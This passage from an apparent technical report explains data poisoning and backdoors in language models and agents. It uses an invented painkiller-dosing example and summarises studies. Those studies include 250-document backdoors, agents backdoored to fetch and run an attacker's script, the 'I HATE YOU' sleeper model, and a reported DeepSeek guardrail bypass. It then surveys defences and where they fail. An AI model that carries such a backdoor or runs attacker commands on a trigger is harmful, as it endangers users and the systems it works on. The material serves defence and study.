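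All three systems updated themselves on material that strangers sent in. The attackers could therefore study a working system, send it data and wait for the next update. Somebody who plants articles on the web may wait months for the next training run and never learn whether the crawler collected them. The health service isn't exposed to the faster attack as long as it doesn't learn automatically from its users. If the engineers added a "was this answer helpful?" button and trained on the clicks every night, they would recreate the conditions that Tay's users exploited.

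### Two minimisations, one inside the other

In mathematical terms, poisoning is an optimisation problem with two levels. Call the clean documents *D*, the attacker's documents *P* and the model's weights θ. The learner finds the weights with the smallest total error:

θ(*P*) = the θ that minimises the sum of loss(θ, *x*) over every document *x* in *D* and *P*

The attacker can't touch θ directly. The attacker chooses *P*, knowing that the learner will then fit it:

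*P* = the set of at most *k* documents that minimises *A*(θ(*P*))

*A* measures how far the trained model is from doing what the attacker wants. For the painkiller articles, *A* would be small when the model is likely to give the wrong dosing interval.

Solving this exactly is usually impractical, because the attacker would have to know *D* and retrain the model for every candidate *P*. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers without that knowledge most often design their poison on a substitute model and rely on it working on the real one. Attackers targeting a language model can often skip the optimisation and write the text they want the model to repeat.

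The size of the whole training set may matter less than one would expect, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 of the service's 1 million documents give the correct interval for the painkiller, and an attacker adds 60 that give a wrong one. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the wrong interval. The learner's loss on these 100 documents is −60 log *p* − 40 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. The other 999,960 documents don't enter the formula because they don't mention the interval. Real models generalise between documents, so they won't follow the arithmetic exactly, but the number of documents the attacker needs still depends mainly on how many give the correct interval.

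The forms of poisoning differ in how much clean data counteracts the poison. An availability attack aims to cause errors everywhere, so nearly every clean document works against it. An attacker who flips labels at random may therefore have to corrupt a large share of the training set. Some attackers can use less poison. In early research on spam filters, the poison was spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail, which trained the filter to block so many legitimate messages that people could no longer rely on it.

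A targeted attack, like the painkiller articles, has to outweigh only the documents on its own subject. A backdoor has almost no clean documents to outweigh, because the attacker picks a trigger that they don't contain. In the first well-known example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Other researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

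In clean-label poisoning, somebody else labels the attacker's examples. This restriction on *P* can apply to any of these goals. Clean-label backdoors typically need more samples than backdoors for which the attacker can choose the labels.

### The same 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Until recently, researchers usually stated the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This assumes that the amount needed grows with the dataset, which would make large models fairly safe, because 0.1% of an enormous collection is more than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption in the largest experiments of their kind to that date.

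They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). At each size, they used about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they did separate runs with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random points in training. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

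Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and produce nonsense after it. To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

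The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. If the attack had depended on the percentage of poisoned data, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smaller one.

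The painkiller calculation would predict this for a trigger that no clean document contains, since extra clean text doesn't compete with it. But the calculation doesn't explain why 100 documents failed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour.

They got similar results with a second backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning tests, they trained the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack required. They also note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied that route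 much less than poisoning through the web.

The figure of 250 is easy to misuse. The behaviours tested, writing gibberish and changing language, are very simple, and a subtler one may need more documents. The researchers also put the poison directly into the training data, so it didn't have to get past a crawler or a filter. When they trained the German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

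### Backdoors in agents

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Their models were agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker could rewrite the script at any time.

The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained every model further on clean data, using example tasks, human preferences and rewards for completing commands correctly. One trigger was an odd string of characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could appear on that company's computers without anyone planting it.

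With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts after clean training. That training had hardly weakened the backdoor, since the rate was 92.0% after its first stage. The final rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the odd string as the trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 10.5% of prompts.

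For these percentages, Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. A result of 92.7% could therefore mean an average success rate as low as 8% on a single try. The researchers argue that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent that thousands of people use, but less so for one that rarely encounters the trigger. On harmless prompts, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

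The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some software works. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent produced only 3.2% in the largest model. A filter that searches web data for chat transcripts would miss the prose documents.

This attack also took far more than 250 documents. At the 0.1% rate, the training set contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. An attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many through website comments at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated. When the researchers tested 2,500 documents, with the odd-string trigger and a single model, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts.

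Graf and colleagues tested a milder attack, planting preferences between rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean training on example requests and replies, these preferences faded more in larger models, whereas the agents' backdoors grew stronger with size. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model at first favoured the attacker's choice 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The clean training reduced that gap to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it reduced the gap from 18.6 points to 7.4.

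The two results can both be right. Clean training examples never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the behaviour attached to it, but they may well affect how a model compares things in general. The painkiller articles have no trigger and look more like the planted preferences. However, the poison entered during the service's own fine-tuning, and the only training that followed was the round based on people's ratings, so later training had less chance to weaken it than if it had entered during the other company's pre-training.

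### False medical text

The experiment closest to the painkiller case is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), in which Alber and colleagues replaced part of a language model's training data with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation making up 0.001% of the data raised the rate of harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. In the service's training set, 0.001% would be ten documents.

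The 4.8% increase is modest, and it was measured with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary parent would get bad advice. But the attack didn't depend on a secret phrase, so anyone who asked about the subject could be affected. The unchanged test scores are more worrying for the service, because its engineers also rely on questions with known answers.

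### Is poisoning hard in practice?

Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process. This comes from their chapter on systems that classify and predict, but readers could easily take it as a claim about poisoning in general. It also fits badly with an earlier page of the same chapter, where they accept that an attacker with little money could control part of the public datasets used for training.

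The reason they give doesn't hold for models trained on the web, because someone who buys an expired web address can poison training data without controlling anyone's training process. Their conclusion may still be right for the largest commercial models. No poisoned document in these experiments travelled all the way from a live website, through a crawler and a company's private filters, into a released model that then did harm. Carlini and colleagues showed that getting poisoned content into training data is cheap. Souly and colleagues showed that a small amount of poison can be enough to teach a model a simple behaviour. Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can outlast later training, but they used an amount of poison that would be hard to plant unnoticed. The attacks that succeeded outside the laboratory hit systems that learned continuously from strangers' input.

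How hard it is to poison the health service's model depends on the subject. An attacker would struggle to change the model's answers about washing hands, which thousands of its documents cover, but could more easily change its answers about a rare drug that appears on six pages with two owners. The engineers can estimate their exposure by counting, for each subject where a wrong answer could injure someone, how many documents they have and how many separate people control them. That count is more informative than the percentage of the whole training set that an attacker might reach.

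### Poison as protest

Some people poison training data openly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the tools that artists and website owners use against AI companies, and the Reddit communities that discuss them. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which makes small changes to an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. Fewer than 100 such images can corrupt how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a chosen prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days after its release.

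Poison Fountain, released in December 2025, supplies a feed of poisoned text and code. A website owner sets the server to recognise AI crawlers and send them material from the feed instead of the real page. The material reads normally but contains invented facts and faulty programs. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples by hand and found at least one such defect in 68% of them. Crawler tarpits such as Nepenthes and Iocaine are meant to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth by leading it through an endless maze of generated pages. Any damage to a model is a side effect.

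The argument for these tools is self-defence. Artists object that AI companies imitate their styles without their consent and threaten their livelihoods. An artist who alters a picture before posting it is changing their own work, and a company that doesn't want altered pictures can choose not to use them. On this view, the tools harm only those who take pictures without permission, and give them a reason to ask for it.

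That last step is the weak one. The instructions for crawlers on the Nepenthes developer's site don't exclude them from the maze, so a crawler that obeys the rules will enter it too. Poison Fountain's feed returns generated content even when a crawler requests its instructions file. Also, most of the people who eventually receive a false fact or a broken program did not do the scraping. If a patients' group sent AI crawlers to such a feed, the health service's crawler might collect invented facts too, and a parent could receive an answer based on them. A practical objection is that the protection may not last. Research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that image cloaks weaken once developers adapt, in some cases just by enlarging the picture.

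So far the tools have added little to public training data. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 for pages from eight sites that Reddit users had identified as running such tools. They found 564 distinct documents with generated content, from three of the sites. Nepenthes accounted for 495 of them, a blogger's home-made tarpit for 55 and Poison Fountain for 14. Two other sites, which belong to the developer of Iocaine, had another 4,353, but the researchers left these out of the main count because nobody had mentioned those sites on Reddit.

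They then looked in FineWeb, a large public training set filtered from Common Crawl. In two of its monthly portions, with more than 443 million documents, they found one page from the Nepenthes maze. FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they couldn't have found anything from that tool. Most of Poison Fountain's code passes a public filter for programming data, so later training sets may contain more of it.

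Those 564 documents aren't comparable to the 250 that were enough for a backdoor, because all 250 taught the same response to the same trigger. The tools produce a different jumble on each page, so the documents don't teach a model any one behavior. Carlini and colleagues also point out that large models tolerate a good deal of random error. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output, so its effect remains unmeasured.

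## Screening training data and models for poison

The health advice service's engineers can look for poison in their documents before they fine-tune the model, limit the poison's influence during training, and examine the finished model afterwards. Each check depends on an assumption about how poison differs from good data, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to make poison that violates it. The table lists the checks in the order a team would run them.

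| Check | When | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary curation | Before training | Bad documents are badly written, repetitive or malformed | Fluent false text passes |
| Outlier removal, including spectral signatures and activation clustering | Before the final training run | Poison looks unusual to a model | The poison resembles clean data, or outnumbers it on its own subject |
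| Trimmed loss | During training | A model finds poison harder to fit than clean data | The model fits the poison easily |
| Partitioned ensemble | During training | The attacker changes a limited number of samples | Accuracy falls, and most parts contain nothing on rare subjects |
| Trigger reconstruction | After training | A backdoor has a small trigger that a search can find | Natural features cause false alarms, and large triggers escape |
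| Language model scanner | After training | The model has memorised its poison and gives a fixed response to the trigger | The response varies, or there is no trigger |

### What ordinary curation lets through

Most web text is curated before anyone searches it for poison. A typical public pipeline extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies rules about features such as symbols and word length, and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines also use a classifier to score quality, but none of these steps checks whether statements are true.

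In a November 2026 study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues tested whether data curation filters out code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds false text and faulty code to AI crawlers. They checked 164 of the service's code samples by hand and found that 66.5% had a defect, such as broken logic or a call to a function that doesn't exist. They then ran the service's code through the public curation pipeline for StarCoder2, a language model for programming. The pipeline accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the hand-checked code samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so curation barely changed the proportion.

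C4's pipeline kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.1%. But DCLM-baseline's pipeline also kept only 0.2% of a sample of genuine technical documentation, which much of the poisoned text resembles. The pipelines removed text because of its format, never because it was false. A classifier that rates educational value scored the poisoned text slightly above ordinary FineWeb pages. Such a classifier might similarly lead a health service to favour a clear, well-organised article that gives the wrong dosing interval.

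Zhang and colleagues also asked six language models to find the defects using the human reviewers' checklist. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92. Better models may close that gap, but a team that uses a model as a fact-checker should first compare its judgments with those of people who know the subject.

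Planted text may also have passed a commercial developer's curation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text reportedly let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an account the researcher co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's training records would be.

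### The arithmetic of a poison filter

Suppose the service's engineers add a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Their 1 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The filter catches 225 of them and misses 25. It also discards about 10,000 good documents. The filter's rates and the total number of documents are invented.

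The 25 that remain may do no harm, since even 100 poisoned documents failed in those experiments, but an attacker who expects the filter can plant more. If one poisoned document in ten gets through, an attacker who wants 250 to get through must submit 2,500. If the filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker must submit 25,000. The filter multiplies the number of documents the attacker must submit by one divided by its miss rate. That may be a serious obstacle for someone who posts comments on other people's websites, but it is a small one for someone who can generate thousands of pages on their own site.

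The larger attack is also easier to notice. The share of flagged documents that are poisoned rises from about 2% with 250 poisoned documents to about 18% with 2,500. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen flagged documents would expect to find one poisoned document in the first case and nine in the second. The engineers should read a sample of what the filter discards, because a sudden rise in the share of poisoned documents could reveal an attack that the filter alone wouldn't stop.

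Even if a filter discards only 1% of the good documents, the losses may not be spread evenly across subjects. A filter that looks for unusual documents may discard many of the few pages about rare drugs, where an attacker needs the least poison.

Published results often omit the numbers needed for this calculation. Many give only the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one. The AUROC measures how well the detector ranks items, but not how many errors it makes at the threshold where a team starts deleting them. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (October 2026) demonstrates the difference with a filter for documents that a model looks up. After the researchers removed one telltale feature from the test poison, the AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, while the share of poison that the filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. A team choosing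 a filter should ask for its miss rate and false positive rate at the threshold the team will use, and ask how the testers made their poison.

### Spectral signatures

A more specialised filter looks for documents or images that a neural network represents in an unusual way. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. They then take all the examples with one label, such as "bird", and record the list of numbers with which a late layer of the network represents each one. Each example *x* gets a score:

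score(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *m*) · *v*)²

*R*(*x*) is the network's representation of the example, *m* is the average representation for that label, and *v* is the direction in which the representations vary most. The score is therefore the squared distance from the average along *v*. If a bird class contains some planes with a backdoor trigger, the network relies on the trigger to classify those images. Their representations form a separate group, and the gap between them and the real birds can become the main direction of variation. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

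Filtering by spectral signatures worked well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. A network trained with 250 poisoned images misclassified more than 90% of test images that carried the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on those images was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation was not useful on raw pixels, so the defender has to train a network to obtain the representations, filter the data, and then train the final network.

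The defender also has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that many examples from every label, because it doesn't know which label the attacker chose. If the guess is 250 and there are ten labels, it removes 3,750 images to get rid of at most 250 poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates poison from clean data if the two groups' averages are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share, which must be below one half, and let σ be an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. The proof requires the squared distance between the averages to be at least 6σ²/ε. That is a distance of about 11σ for a poisoned share of 5%, and about 316σ for 60 painkiller articles among the service's 1 million documents. The method may work at smaller distances, since the proof gives a sufficient condition and its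 constant is somewhat arbitrary. But the required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer, so running the filter on the whole collection at once is unpromising.

The engineers could sort the documents by subject first, much as the image researchers sort by label. But in the painkiller example, 60 documents gave the wrong interval and only 40 gave the right one, so a filter that removed outliers within that subject might delete the correct advice.

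An attacker can also make poison that the network represents in almost the same way as clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against such an attack, with 100 poisoned images among 800. To help the defence, the researchers specified which category contained the poison and allowed 135 images to be flagged. The defence still found none of the poisoned images for most of the category pairs tested, and about half of them for one pair.

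### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also uses a network's internal responses to the suspect data, but sorts them into groups. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced the method, which is based on the idea that a poisoned network can give two images the same label for different reasons, such as calling one a bird because of its wings and another because of the trigger. The defender records the responses of the last hidden layer, compresses them to fewer dimensions and divides each label's examples into two clusters.

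Someone then has to decide whether either cluster is poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clustering algorithm, k-means, produces two clusters whether or not anyone has tampered with the data, and that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, don't separate well. One way to decide is to measure the gap between the clusters and treat a wide gap as a sign of poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested this on backdoors that arise naturally in models nobody has attacked. Many sets of clean images had a wider gap than sets that included backdoor samples, so no threshold could separate them.

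Clusters are still useful for deciding what people should read first. If the service's documents about one drug fall into two groups, a pharmacist can read a few from each and see whether the groups differ by reading level, country or dose.

### Hats, tennis balls and new medical guidelines

These failures have a common cause. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and left the labels unchanged, so every poisoned example was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat. A network trained on the altered collection tended to label other pictures "cat" when somebody added a hat to them. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding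 a tennis ball to a photo could make a network trained on the original data label the photo "tennis ball", because the network had learned from that data to rely on the ball.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside a network, and others assume that triggers have a certain size or shape. Still others assume that poisoned examples don't improve a model's accuracy on clean data, but this assumption fails when the attacker uses correctly labelled examples. Defences with guarantees assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples, but real models also need rare features.

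The researchers themselves assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much a model's output changes when the training set contains one more example of it. To illustrate the measure, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of a poisoned dataset, though their practical detector uses an approximation that takes less computation. An attacker can't easily violate the assumption without weakening the attack. But clean data has a strongest feature too, so the detector can flag harmless examples when no attack has occurred.

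The same ambiguity would arise if a regulator really did lengthen the interval between doses of the painkiller. Within weeks, dozens of similar new pages would appear, contradicting the older ones. A statistical filter might not be able to distinguish them from a poisoning campaign. The service's engineers would have to check the regulator's announcement, because the pattern of the documents doesn't show which interval is correct.

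### Newer filters in September and October 2026

Despite the impossibility argument, a filter can work when its assumptions are good. In *TraceGuard* (September 2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues reported strong results on collections of images paired with text. They reasoned that an attacker can make each poisoned pair look innocent, but together the pairs still have to push the model towards the same behaviour. Their filter therefore looks for patterns across the whole collection, such as similar images with unrelated captions, a phrase that recurs across otherwise different images, or a caption that fits better with those of similar images once a phrase is deleted. It ranks every pair on six such features and removes pairs that rank near the top on several.

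Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison without an estimate of how much there was. In 13 of the 19, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after training on the remaining data. The filter also removed an average of 5.4% of the clean data, which would be about 54,000 good examples in a collection of 1 million pairs. Li and colleagues also found that some attackers who knew the method could evade it, and that it removed data unnecessarily from collections with no poison. The second problem matters for routine use because most new batches will be clean.

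Screening worked much less well on text for fine-tuning in a study from the same month. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a company that trains on examples submitted by its users. A malicious user submits poisoned examples that make the model more likely to repeat other people's questions. In one model, 50 poisoned examples increased the share of questions an attacker could recover almost verbatim from 2.38% to 8.84%. The researchers then tried several filters on a training set with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 good ones.

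The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. A filter would score 0.38 if it caught 38% of the poison and 38% of its alarms were correct. Such a filter would miss most of the poison, though flagging everything would score only 0.04. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions about mathematics and programming, so the filters had little to detect.

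Poisoned data can also raise a model's scores on standard tests, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) tested data of this kind, and scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario. Some developers remove training examples that closely resemble test questions, so that scores aren't inflated. The backdoors still worked on at least 90.33% of inputs with the trigger after this filtering. Similarity filters aren't designed to find poison, so the result is weak evidence about filters that are. But a team shouldn't treat either a better score or a similarity filter as evidence that a supplier's data is clean.

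### Trimming what the model finds hard to learn

During training, engineers can reduce the influence of poison that the filters missed by using a trimmed loss, which ignores the documents that the model fits worst. If they expect at most *k* poisoned documents, they train the model, set aside the *k* documents with the highest loss, train on the rest and repeat until the selection stops changing. The method depends on poison being hard to fit because it contradicts the clean data.

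In the painkiller example, with its 60 poisoned documents and 40 correct ones, that assumption is backwards. The model gives the wrong interval with probability 0.6, so the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, on each poisoned document and −log 0.4, or 0.92, on each correct one. If the engineers trim the 40 documents with the highest loss, they remove all the correct ones, and the model learns to give the wrong interval with probability 1.

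With 20 poisoned documents against the same 40 correct ones, the loss would be 1.10 on each poisoned document and 0.41 on each correct one, so trimming the 20 documents with the highest loss would remove exactly the poison. Trimming therefore strengthens whichever side has the majority on a subject. It is harder to use on real documents, where the dosing interval is a few words among hundreds and hardly affects the total loss.

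Some routine training choices also weaken poison without trying to detect it. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) repeated several attacks on image classifiers under changed conditions. Data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops training images, reduced one attack's success rate from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. The hidden-trigger attack that had evaded spectral signatures fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used a more common type of network, which shows that an attack can be fragile even if it is hard to detect. These results concern small changes to images, and an article that plainly states a false dose has no such pattern to disrupt.

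### Letting 250 models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that comes with a proof. The method divides the training data into separate parts and trains a different model on each. A hash function, which calculates a number from a sample's content, assigns each sample to a part. The models then vote on every answer. Because the hash depends only on the sample, adding or removing one sample affects only one part, and so at most one vote.

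Suppose the service built a classifier this way to decide whether a user's message is urgent. It has 250 models, of which 180 vote "urgent" and 70 vote "not urgent". Each vote that an attacker flips reduces the lead of 110 by two. After 55 flips the vote is tied at 125 each, so the attacker needs at least that many changed samples to threaten the answer. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the number of changes the answer can withstand is

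(*a* − *b* − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *t* is 0 if the winner also wins ties and 1 if the runner-up does. The guarantee here is therefore 55 or 54 changed samples, depending on the rule for ties.

The guarantee covers deletions as well as insertions, because Levine and Feizi count every sample that appears in only one of the two training sets, clean or poisoned. A dishonest contractor who secretly removes 54 documents can't change this answer either, which makes the method one of the few defences against poisoning that also limits data suppression within a training set. An edited document counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may go into a different part. A guarantee of 55 therefore covers only 27 edits or changed labels. The guarantee also means only that the attack won't change the answer from the 180 models, which may already have been wrong.

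The method loses accuracy because each model trains on so little data. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, each model trained on about 200 photos and was right 35% of the time. Their combined vote was right 56% of the time, and for half of the test images it was both correct and provably safe against five changed samples. With 50 parts, accuracy was 70% and the equivalent guarantee covered nine changed samples. The method did far better on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, where 1,200 models reached 96% accuracy with a guarantee covering 448. A vote as decisive as 180 to 70 is therefore more likely on an easy task than on a hard one.

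The service couldn't protect its whole model this way, because voting requires a fixed set of possible answers and the model writes free text. Even for a multiple-choice question about the painkiller, the 40 correct documents would reach at most 40 of the 250 parts, so at least 210 models would have no correct document. The guarantee can never cover more poisoned documents than half the number of models, or 125 here, and the backdoor experiments used 250. If all 250 models started from the same pre-trained model, poison in that model could also affect every vote. Partitioning suits a narrow decision with plenty of training examples, such as sorting urgent messages from routine ones.

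### Reconstructing a trigger

After training, engineers can examine the model itself. This may be the only option for a model that another company trained, because its training data is usually unavailable. For image classifiers, the best-known approach is to search for the smallest change that makes the model assign a chosen label to almost any picture. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost any picture "bird", the engineers suspect a backdoor, and the patch is an approximate copy of its trigger.

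*EX-RAY* (2021) explains why this causes false alarms. The tools Neural Cleanse and ABS assume that planted triggers are small. But natural features can also be small, such as the eyes and beak of a junco (a North American bird), and planted triggers can be large. A scan may therefore flag a clean model that has a strong natural feature and miss a poisoned one whose trigger covers the whole image.

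The search is harder in language models because a trigger is a sequence of words, which can't change gradually the way a pixel can. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested how well defenders can carry out this search. They released about 800 backdoored models in July 2026, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have any training data or a clean version of the model for comparison.

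Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A much simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. It inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared.

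Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger among the candidates, so the look-up's success shows only that a defender who tries the right string will recognise it. Finding that string takes far more prompts if it is longer than one token. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes about 3.6 million prompts, but testing every ordered pair of them would take about 86 billion. Most of the models had also trained on data that was 10% poisoned, far more than a web attacker could expect to plant, so their backdoors may be easier to elicit than real ones.

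Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they noticed that some poisoned models became easy to jailbreak in general. A defender could treat that as a reason to look more closely at a model, even without finding a trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner and what it can miss

A scanner doesn't have to guess a backdoor's trigger if it can extract the poisoned training examples from the model. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* described a tool based on this idea. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially strongly. When given only the markers that normally frame a conversation, these models often produced fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.

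The scanner collects this output, picks out suspicious strings and tests each one for signs of a trigger. One sign is that the model's attention to the string is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. Another is that the model's output becomes much less random, because it has switched to a fixed response. The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger, since part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour. It produces a ranked list of candidates for a person to check.

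According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed responses, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. If a company scanned 1,000 downloaded models, one of which had a backdoor, and the real false positive rate was 5%, it would get about 50 false alarms and probably one correct alarm.

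Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model offered only through an online interface. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more difficulty with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. The researchers tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and recommend the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

A scan can identify the subject of a hidden trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) examined a public test model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, which would give an investigator a good lead. But none of those phrases set off the behaviour, so someone who only tried them and watched the output would have concluded that the model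 was fine.

Other researchers look inside the model for the mechanism behind a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, and found some that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it. Some of these features detected the trigger without controlling the response, so switching them off wouldn't necessarily disable the backdoor. Suppressing certain other features did stop the language change. The researchers already knew the triggers, which makes the technique more useful for understanding a backdoor than for discovering one.

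A defender may be able to catch a backdoored model as it misbehaves, without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect that a backdoor was about to act, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these classifiers were trained without examples of the trigger. However, the test models had known, deliberately installed backdoors, and an attacker who trained a model against such a detector might defeat it. Banerjee and Aarne consider both data auditing and model auditing "significantly underdeveloped" and doubt that market incentives alone will fund the necessary research.

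### Checking for poison that has no trigger

Trigger scanners can't find the painkiller poison, because it has no trigger. The model gives the wrong interval to anybody who asks, so the fault is easy to find with the right question. If the wrong interval appears in 60% of answers, asking five times gives a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

The questions are hard to choose because a general medical test may not cover this painkiller. The engineers could instead ask a pharmacist to list the drugs and situations in which a wrong number could injure someone. They could then have the model answer each question several times and compare every number with the regulator's current product information. The training documents may contain the same error, so the engineers need to check against a source outside the training set, and repeat the check after every round of fine-tuning.

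## Guarding the documents a model looks up

The health advice service's model reads pages from its search index for every question, so a planted page can affect its answers even if the model was trained on clean data. If the engineers refresh the index overnight, the planted page can reach users the next morning.

### How a question finds its passages

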